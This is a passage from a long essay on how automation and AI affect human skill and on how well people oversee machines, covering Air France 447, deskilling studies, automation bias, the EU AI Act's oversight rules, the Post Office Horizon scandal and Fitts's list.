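A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The engines and controls were working, but BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling. They probably also never realised that the initial problem was only a loss of speed readings, for which there was a procedure.

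Much of this fits Bainbridge's account. The automation handed over a difficult task without warning to pilots who had not been flying the aircraft and had to work out what was wrong while trying to control it. Neither copilot had received in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. The copilot on the left had 6,547 flying hours, but in the previous six months he had made only nine landings in 204 hours of flying.

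On that evidence, the copilots' trouble looks more like a skill they never learned than one they forgot. They had spent thousands of hours in airliners but had little chance to learn how to fly one by hand at high altitude.

But skill was only part of the problem. BEA also noted that no display clearly showed the crew that the speed measurements disagreed. The designers had made the stall warning cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the copilot finally lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action set off the alarm. Better training or a better alarm might have helped the crew cope. The accident shows how Bainbridge's problem can kill people, but a single crash can't show whether autopilots cause more deaths than they prevent.

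### What experts forget

Pilots' hand-flying skills seem to survive disuse better than the thinking that goes with them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, and only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off.

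The pilots still steered fairly well. During the arrival, they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 48 attempts without the aids and 1 of 48 with the autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after giving up the landing, and three went below the minimum permitted altitude. The pilots remembered how to work the old radio equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next.

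The researchers also gave the pilots a fault much like the one on Air France 447, blocking the simulated airspeed sensors and disabling the messages that would have identified the problem. Fifteen of the 16 pilots trusted the false speed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, as the Air France crew should have done, but half of the 16 went on to set off the warning between four and thirteen times.

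The pilots were a small group of volunteers who knew they were in an experiment. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Inattention may have let their skills fade, or they may always have been less careful. The overall pattern is believable because it matches a 1971 experiment in which trained pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but forgot procedures. Casner and colleagues caution that hand-eye skills last only if pilots first learn them thoroughly.

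In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% afterwards, or 60 fewer in every 1,000.

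The comparison covered about 1,400 examinations from the three months before and after the change. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so a heavier workload or different patients might explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. It seems at least as likely that the doctors had got used to a box appearing on the screen and were searching less carefully, which is just as bad for a patient whose growth is missed. If so, they might have recovered after a few weeks without the system, but the study did not test this.

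### What beginners never learn

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned learners to work with or without it. Yao summarises the best-known school experiment, by Bastani and colleagues (2025). Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics. Some used an ordinary ChatGPT-style chatbot, some used a version that teachers had helped restrict to giving hints rather than answers, and some used neither.

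The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice grades by 48%, but in exams without AI these students scored 17% lower than those who had practised without it. The restricted tutor also raised practice grades, and its users did about as well in the exams as students who had practised without AI. That is a good reason to prefer the tutor to the ordinary chatbot, but it doesn't show that students learned more with the tutor than without AI. The exams came straight after the practice sessions, so they didn't measure how much students would remember months later.

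*Process-Constituted Intelligence* also describes a more encouraging trial, in which students with a carefully designed AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active classroom. That tutor also made students do the reasoning themselves. The researchers tested learning immediately after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show how long the gain lasted.

Professionals can fail to learn in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. All then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27 and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors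 and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

The programmers who had AI used it very differently. Four handed over all the coding, finished in about 20 minutes and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, finished in about 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more however they used AI. The experiment was short, the quiz came right after the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin had told everyone to work as fast as they could.

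The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to learn even less from agents that complete whole tasks, because writing a question to a chatbot at least makes people think about the problem. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

In the researchers' first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, they gave stricter warnings, and about 25% still did. Some of them may have depended on AI, though others probably just wanted to finish quickly and collect their fee.

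Interviews suggest that something similar happens at work. Most of the 13 junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learned more superficially with AI than by reading and trial and error. Twelve said they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something and saved their questions for topics such as project conventions and overall design. Seniors are presumably interrupted less as a result, but they could also use those small questions to find out what a junior had misunderstood. Some juniors protect themselves with rules, such as never using a function they don't understand. These findings are the impressions of 13 people, so they can't show how common any of this is.

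### Null results and gains

Not every experiment finds a loss. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved logic puzzles alone, then with randomly assigned access to no help, cheap help or expensive help, then alone again. The "AI" was a button they could pay to use, which revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. In the last stage, all three groups were equally accurate, but those who had been offered cheap help took about 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had been offered none.

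Wu and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which people who asked for help later did worse than people who did not. This is weaker evidence of harm, because people who found the puzzles hard had more reason to ask. The researchers try to allow for this with a statistical model that adjusts for initial ability. In that model, people who spent more of their time thinking before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference. The equal accuracy in the randomised comparison isn't conclusive either, because about 40% of the people who could ask for help never did, which would have hidden much of any effect.

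Yao's own study covers years of practice by 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Yao had to guess who used AI by looking for habits it might produce, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users, those who showed this pattern more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT came out, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Among people who had entered elite contests that forbid AI, Yao found no significant link. For some of the newer contestants, a shift towards the pattern was associated with slightly better team results.

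Yao suggests that the contests select people who use AI to help them practise rather than to avoid practising. That could be right, but good programmers working without AI also solve problems at the first attempt, so the pattern may mean different things in the two groups.

Other studies Yao reviews found that people kept some benefit after the machine was gone. In a call centre, workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster when it was down than they had before getting it. Players who trained with chess computers gained about 11 rating points a year, with the gains mostly among lower-level players. After three months with AI, senior patent lawyers did better than a control group on a task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly.

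These results fit the idea that people learn when they keep doing the difficult part themselves. They are harder to reconcile with a general claim that using a machine makes people worse. A player who practises against a chess computer, for example, still has to find her own moves. The lawyers' results also suggest that AI is safer for people who already know the work, though novices gain the most speed from it and so are the most tempted to rely on it.

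Nobody has yet shown that AI causes a lasting decline in people's thinking. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) make this point about the early research in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, including a much-discussed study by Kosmyna and colleagues. In that study, 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. Those who used a chatbot were worse at quoting what they had just written, and recordings of their brain activity showed weaker connections between regions during the task. We would expect people to remember sentences less well when they had not composed them. The results don't show a change in their brains that would persist when they next wrote alone.

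A slow decline in skill could easily go unnoticed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies can see how millions of people use AI but not what they learn, and that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale. A company whose programmers produce more code this year has no record of what they could have done without the assistant. Chalkidis and Søgaard think this is one reason AI developers have concentrated on other risks, such as offensive replies, which are easier to identify than a decline in a user's ability that takes many conversations to detect.

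### Losses that were worth it

People have worried at least since ancient Greece that relying on a tool would weaken their own abilities. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who rejects the invention of writing because it will make people forgetful. The king was probably right that people who can write things down memorise less, but few readers would give up writing to get that memory back.

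Calculators are a more recent example. Most adults do long division badly, if at all, and engineers no longer use slide rules. Shen and Tamkin cite accounting software, which freed accountants from raw calculation to work on better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Skills take time to learn and maintain, so someone who keeps every skill her grandparents had will have little time to learn new ones.

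Even a loss of skill as large as the one the Polish doctors seem to have suffered could be worth accepting. Suppose a hospital does 100,000 bowel examinations and its AI is unavailable for 1,000 of them. If the doctors' unaided skill has fallen as much as the study suggests, in those 1,000 examinations they will miss adenomas in about 60 patients that they would once have found. The hospital will still find adenomas in more patients overall if the AI helps the doctors find them in more than 60 extra patients among the other 99,000, or about six in every 10,000. A moderately useful system could easily do that. This calculation assumes that the doctors' skill doesn't decline further, and that they don't need it to notice the AI's mistakes.

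Writing and calculators are less reassuring precedents for chatbots than they seem. A notebook stores thoughts but doesn't produce them. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that calculators replace a much narrower skill than chatbots do, and most children still learn arithmetic before they rely on a calculator. A student who uses a chatbot for everything may have no work left to practise on. People are also poor judges of losses that happened before they were born. Nobody alive misses having a Greek bard's memory, but they wouldn't miss it even if the loss were enormous.

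### Which skills are worth keeping?

History can't show which skills people should keep, but it helps to ask whether anyone will need a skill when the machine fails, whether people need it to judge the machine's work, and whether they value it for itself.

Human skill matters most in failures that leave someone time to act but not to get help or wait for a repair. Someone whose calculator breaks can borrow another, and most programmers can wait out an hour without their coding assistant. The Air France copilots had less than a minute before the aircraft was outside its normal flight conditions. Some failures are too fast for even a skilled person. For a nuclear reactor that can go wrong within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and said that if designers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

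Better machines fail less often, which weakens the case for paying people to stay in practice. But the people who have to deal with the rare failure will be less ready for it, and by then there may be fewer of them. If the failures that remain are the disastrous ones, judging a skill by how often it is needed will make it look less useful than it is.

Checking a machine's work sometimes takes much the same skill as doing it. A doctor who checks an AI system's marks has to recognise adenomas herself, including any the system missed. Programmers have to understand code to find the errors in it, and this was where Shen and Tamkin's AI users did worst. Other work is much easier to check. Anyone who knows the alphabet can see whether a computer has sorted a list of names correctly, without knowing any sorting method. Before dropping a skill, a school or employer should find out whether people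 can check the machine's work without it.

People who keep a skill can still judge badly. If a machine makes better decisions than people because it takes more into account, a person who redoes its work by hand may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Skilled people also fail to check reliable machines, more from inattention than from lack of ability. In Casner's simulator, all 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not look at the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Someone checking a machine therefore usually needs the skill, and also needs a reason to use it and enough time.

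People may want to keep a skill even if neither of these practical reasons applies. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. Perhaps the operators were bored or wanted to be sure they could still run it. She observed that skill gives workers much of their standing, at work and outside it, and that workers who now only monitor machines may hold out for high pay because it is the last sign of their former status. Their loss of status is real, even if an economist might call the pay unjustified.

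People can often keep up a skill they enjoy without anyone's help. They still play chess, though computers have beaten the best players for decades. In Asimov's "The Feeling of Power", a programmer who likes multiplying in his head needs nobody's permission to do it. Keeping a skill as part of a paid job is harder once a machine does the work more cheaply, because customers pay for the result.

Schoolwork is different because its purpose is practice rather than the finished product. A teacher sets an essay on *Macbeth* so that the student will have to read closely, form an opinion and defend it. A student who has a chatbot write the essay misses that practice. An adult who has one write a routine letter may lose nothing she cares about, so a rule that suits a classroom may be needlessly strict in an office.

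A society can keep a skill even if most of its members lose it. A few thousand people who understand a machine thoroughly might be enough to repair and check it for everyone else, much as a small group makes the tapes in Asimov's "Profession". But those experts would have to start as novices, and novices' learning seems to suffer most when a machine does the practice for them. No one could know at the start which novices would become experts, so many more people would have to learn the skill by practicing it themselves than would ever need it.

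## Can a person reliably check a machine that is usually right?

Experts who stay in practice protect everyone else only if they notice when the machine is wrong and act on it. Automation bias can stop them in two ways. A radiologist makes an error of commission when she agrees with a program that labels a harmless lump as cancer. She makes an error of omission when she misses a cancer because the program marked nothing.

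### Rare errors and ready answers

Bainbridge doubted that anyone could watch an uneventful display closely for long, and later experiments on visual search support her. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. People who almost never find anything stop looking sooner. Someone who checks a machine that errs once in 100 cases is in much the same position, so as a machine improves, its checker may miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

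An answer on the screen also affects what people think they see. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

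Experience helped, but the best radiologists still got more than half of those images wrong. The AI product was fictional, and a hospital would probably not keep one that was wrong 30% of the time. The experiment is better evidence that a suggestion can sway an expert than of how often this happens in a clinic.

### Wrong advice from chatbots

Doctors who have learned about the weaknesses of AI can still follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

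The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations shown to half the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw the unaltered advice. Statistical adjustment widened the gap to 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one.

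Every doctor in the trial had taken the course and had ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the course helped or whether the doctors who saw the errors would have done better alone. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests the doctors might have. Correct AI advice helped the professionals a great deal, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy below its starting level.

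Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny, as distinct from using a tool to help with one's own reasoning. In their first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

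Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. People without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71% right when it was set to be correct and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They opened it on just over half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. Their confidence was 77 points out of 100, compared with 65 for the people working alone.

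"Surrender" may be too harsh a word for some of this behavior. Nobody told the participants that the chatbot would be wrong about half the time, and people used to a chatbot that handles such puzzles well have a reason to copy its answer. Participants with the chatbot scored about 51% on average across right and wrong advice, slightly better than those without it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be sensible. More worryingly, participants' confidence did not clearly fall as the number of wrong answers rose, so they had little sense of when to be careful.

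Advice can also make people stop admitting that they don't know. In experiments described by Constantin (2026) in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% once people saw AI advice, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. The fall in accuracy is no surprise, because the researchers had chosen questions on which the AI was almost always wrong. The fall in "I don't know" answers matters more, because a reviewer who never feels unsure has no reason to check again. But the paper on these experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), concedes that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right has as strong an effect on this willingness.

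### Time and blame

Checking takes time, and organisations often buy machines to save time. In *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 40 experienced programmers built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers estimated how many steps each programmer would have needed without AI, then calculated what share of those steps the tools had saved. That share was 45% for the one-hour group and 31% for the four-hour group. The one-hour group also copied more of the AI output directly.

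Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time, but they were worse at solving puzzles themselves. Among frequent users, accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice fell from 20% to 12%. A deadline can therefore make people less able to replace a machine's wrong answer with a correct one, even when it doesn't make them more trusting.

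Disagreeing with a machine can also be risky. A clerk who wrongly overrules a computer has to explain herself, whereas one who wrongly follows it can blame the computer. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in 100. A 2019 account by AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the program was objective. The low rate doesn't prove that the clerks were failing, since the program might have been right, but it would be hard to tell from the decisions of clerks who were afraid to disagree.

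### When review raises accuracy

Catching some of the machine's errors isn't enough, because a reviewer can also make right answers wrong. Let *p* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones.

Accuracy before review is *p*. Afterwards it is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, which adds the right answers she leaves alone to the wrong ones she repairs. The difference between the two is (1 − *p*)*c* − *pf*, so review raises accuracy only if

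(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *f*

Suppose the reviewer sees 1,000 cases and spoils 5% of the machine's right answers.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors before review | Right answers spoiled | Share of errors she must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 95% | 50 | 47.5 | 95% |
| 99% | 10 | 49.5 | Impossible |

At 90% accuracy, she has to repair more than 45 of the 100 errors to improve accuracy. At 99%, even if she repairs all ten errors, she also spoils about 50 right answers, so accuracy drops to about 95%. A checker who catches every error would improve on this machine only if she spoiled fewer than about one right answer in 100. If she caught only half the errors, the limit would be about one in 200.

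Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives a rough idea of how well real people might check a machine. When participants consulted the chatbot, they rejected 7.3% of its right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones. Some of those who rejected a wrong answer probably gave a different wrong answer, so participants corrected at most 20.2% of the wrong answers. At these rates, review would raise accuracy only if the machine were right less than about 73% of the time.

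That figure comes from volunteers solving puzzles and should not be applied to radiologists. The two rates also vary from machine to machine. People who see very few errors may stop looking, which lowers *c*, but they also interfere less, which lowers *f*. A reviewer who approves everything adds the cost of her salary without changing accuracy.

### When some errors cost more

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, which is often unreasonable. A patient may die if a program misses her cancer, while a needless second scan means an anxious week. If correcting one of the machine's errors is worth *K* times as much as avoiding one spoiled answer, review is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *c* × *K* > *p* × *f*.

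A reviewer checking the machine that is right 99% of the time might catch half its errors and spoil 5% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, she would correct five errors and introduce about 50. Review is then worthwhile if the benefit of one correction outweighs the harm of about ten new errors, as it surely does when a correction saves a life and a new error causes a week of anxiety.

But this works only if the reviewer's own mistakes are the less harmful kind. If she can also dismiss a cancer that the program found, some of her mistakes will be as deadly as the errors she corrects. A hospital could prevent this by letting her call back patients whom the program cleared, but not clear patients whom it flagged. The program would then need to raise few enough false alarms for the clinic to handle.

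The harm done by different mistakes can also be a reason against human review. An operator who cancels a correct emergency shutdown may do far more damage than one who lets an unnecessary shutdown go ahead. In that case, even a reviewer who very rarely interferes could be too dangerous.

### Laws that require a human reviewer

European law relies heavily on people to check machines. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, designers must build these systems so that people can oversee them. Under the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their own tendency to over-rely on the system.

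Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these systems. The EU changed the timetable in 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

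The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias looks weak given the evidence. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about the limits of chatbots, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law puts too much responsibility on companies that supply AI systems. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases a clerk must handle each hour. The analysis also argues that courts would probably find a duty of awareness hard to enforce. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a stop button works than whether a clerk was aware of her own bias.

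For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A second reviewer helps most when the two would make different mistakes, but if both start from the same suggested match, they may well make the same mistake.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

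European data protection authorities have said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by paying someone to approve whatever the computer produces, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. These interpretations make it harder for companies to pretend that a person made the decision, but they don't improve the person's judgment.

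### Green's critique

One critic complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that many people now treat human oversight as a "panacea". Ben Green developed the objection most fully in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He argues that most people can't do what the policies ask of them. Worse, he thinks the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms, because the promise of a human check reassures the public. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line worker rather than on the agency or the company that sold the software.

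Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency used the algorithm.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several reasons besides accuracy to involve a person, including respect for the dignity of those affected and having somebody who can be held accountable. A tenant facing eviction may reasonably want a person to hear her side, even if that person changes few decisions. This is a good reason to hold a hearing, but it does not justify presenting the hearing as a safeguard against the computer's errors.

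Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that the people who oversee AI are unreliable and would treat them on the same principles as democracies treat officials. Democracies assume that officials may be incompetent or badly motivated, so they use fixed terms, collective decisions and courts that can overturn rulings. His proposal is fairly close to Green's, since both would make institutions responsible for whether oversight works.

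Green's demand for evidence seems right. Based on the formula, that evidence should include how many errors reviewers correct and how many right answers they change to wrong ones. An agency could measure both by giving its reviewers a batch of cases with known answers. But a test before launch can cover only the errors somebody has thought of, so after launch the agency also needs to hear from people who believe the machine got their case wrong. These people often know facts that are missing from the machine's data, and their complaints direct reviewers to cases where an error is more likely.

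### Horizon and the subpostmasters

Thousands of people could tell the British Post Office that its computer system was wrong, but for years it did not believe them. The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, who were self-employed and ran most of the branches, began to see shortfalls they could not explain. Their contracts made them responsible for losses, and many used their savings to pay. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar crimes based on Horizon's figures, mostly in cases brought by the Post Office itself.

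Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He lost in 2007, and an order to pay £321,000 in legal costs bankrupted him.

In 2019 a group of 555 claimants won in the High Court. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. He called the Post Office's insistence that the system was reliable "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

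Horizon was probably right nearly all the time, which helps explain why the Post Office trusted it. But when theft is rare, even a system that seldom errs can report more false shortfalls than real ones. If one monthly account in 1,000 showed a false shortfall, and one in 2,000 showed a real one caused by theft, two out of three people under suspicion would be innocent.

English law made the mistake harder to correct. Since 2000, courts had presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The records that might have provided this evidence belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office, and subpostmasters could rarely get them.

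The Post Office scandal is only partly a case of automation bias. The subpostmasters noticed the errors, and some people at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about bugs while the prosecutions continued. The Post Office also had its reputation and a lot of money to protect. Teaching its staff about automation bias would probably not have been enough. The subpostmasters needed access to the system's records and someone outside the Post Office with the power to investigate.

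### Remedies that researchers have tested

Researchers have tried many methods to make people rely on AI more selectively, with mixed success. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people could tell good advice from bad. The methods helped in seven studies, made things worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about doctors or judges.

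A remedy has to be judged on both rates in the formula, because a warning that makes people suspicious of everything would lead them to correct more errors but also to wrongly change more right answers.

One of the more promising ideas is to ask people to commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's answer, so that the answer can't anchor them. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), this and similar ways of interrupting automatic acceptance reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in single decisions. But three such methods failed when 373 people in an experiment judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed most clearly among people who do not much enjoy thinking hard.

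Judging a case before seeing the machine's answer uses up most of the time the machine was supposed to save, and people may resent it. When Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several designs in 2021, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An employer who lets staff choose their own software may therefore end up with the kind that reduces over-reliance least.

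*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of a machine's advice do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. This may be because people take a fluent explanation as a sign that the answer is right.

Showing people the underlying evidence may work better. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to accept an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the documents behind the verdict in the same window. They overwhelmingly called these documents the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed flawed.

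People may find evidence useful and still make the wrong decision, or they may not bother to look at it. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, participants clicked on at least one of the sources listed in a chatbot's answer only 22 to 28% of the time. Showing people the documents directly removes some of the effort of checking, but it can't help a reviewer who has 30 seconds for each case.

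In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious, deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

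The rating averaged the opinions of three other language models, so the doctors had a second set of machines to help them check the first. This is reasonable if the models make different mistakes, but an error that all of them would make would get a green light. The researchers' deliberate errors may have been easier for other models to spot than a shared error of this kind.

Rewards and feedback have also helped people catch a machine's mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. At these rates, their review could make the final answers more accurate than the machine's own as long as the machine was right less than about 84%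 of the time, compared with 62% for the control group. Even so, they followed most of the wrong advice. Few jobs give feedback this quickly. A doctor, for example, may not learn for months that a diagnosis was wrong.

Planting known errors can give people feedback on their checking while they work. At many airports, software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a harmless bag and tells the screener whether she caught it. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep finding targets when the targets became rare again.

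An employer could likewise plant errors in the output of a medical or legal AI system, as long as it removed every one before anyone acted on it. The results would also show which reviewers had stopped checking. The two trials with doctors used planted errors only to measure performance, so they don't show whether regular planting would keep doctors alert over months of ordinary work. Regular planting would also train reviewers mainly to find the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant.

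## How should work be divided between people and machines?

People can work with a machine by checking its answers, though they are often bad at this. They can also do a task themselves and have the machine intervene when needed, or take only the cases that the machine is likely to get wrong. Engineers have wanted a general method for choosing among such arrangements since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on designing future air traffic control systems.

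### Fitts's list

Fitts and his nine co-authors listed what people did better than the machines of the time, and what the machines did better than people. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce all eleven entries, which in simpler words are:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Noticing very faint lights and sounds | Responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
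| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Reasoning from examples to general rules | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts's group warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also matter. Taken literally, without these caveats, their list implies automating whatever a machine does better and leaving the rest to people.

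They were right to be careful. A phone now stores more than anyone could remember, and software finds tumours that radiologists miss in X-rays. Language models improvise and give opinions on almost anything, though people still argue about how good their judgement is. The list also doesn't help with tasks that people and machines do equally well or badly.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list's main idea, that people automate a task mostly because a machine does it better. But they value it as a theory that explains what engineers have already done, and don't think engineers should use it to make decisions. Their defense therefore gives little help to a hospital choosing between two arrangements.

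Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject such lists altogether. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They deny that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, and that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged.

Suppose a delivery firm buys software to plan the routes its dispatcher has always planned by hand. On Fitts's list, calculation goes to the computer and judgement stays with the dispatcher. But her job is now to type in delivery times, explain odd routes to annoyed drivers and watch for mistakes. She no longer plans routes every morning, so she stops learning which streets flood and which customers are slow to answer the door. Her judgement, which the firm was relying on when it divided the work, may get worse within a few years.

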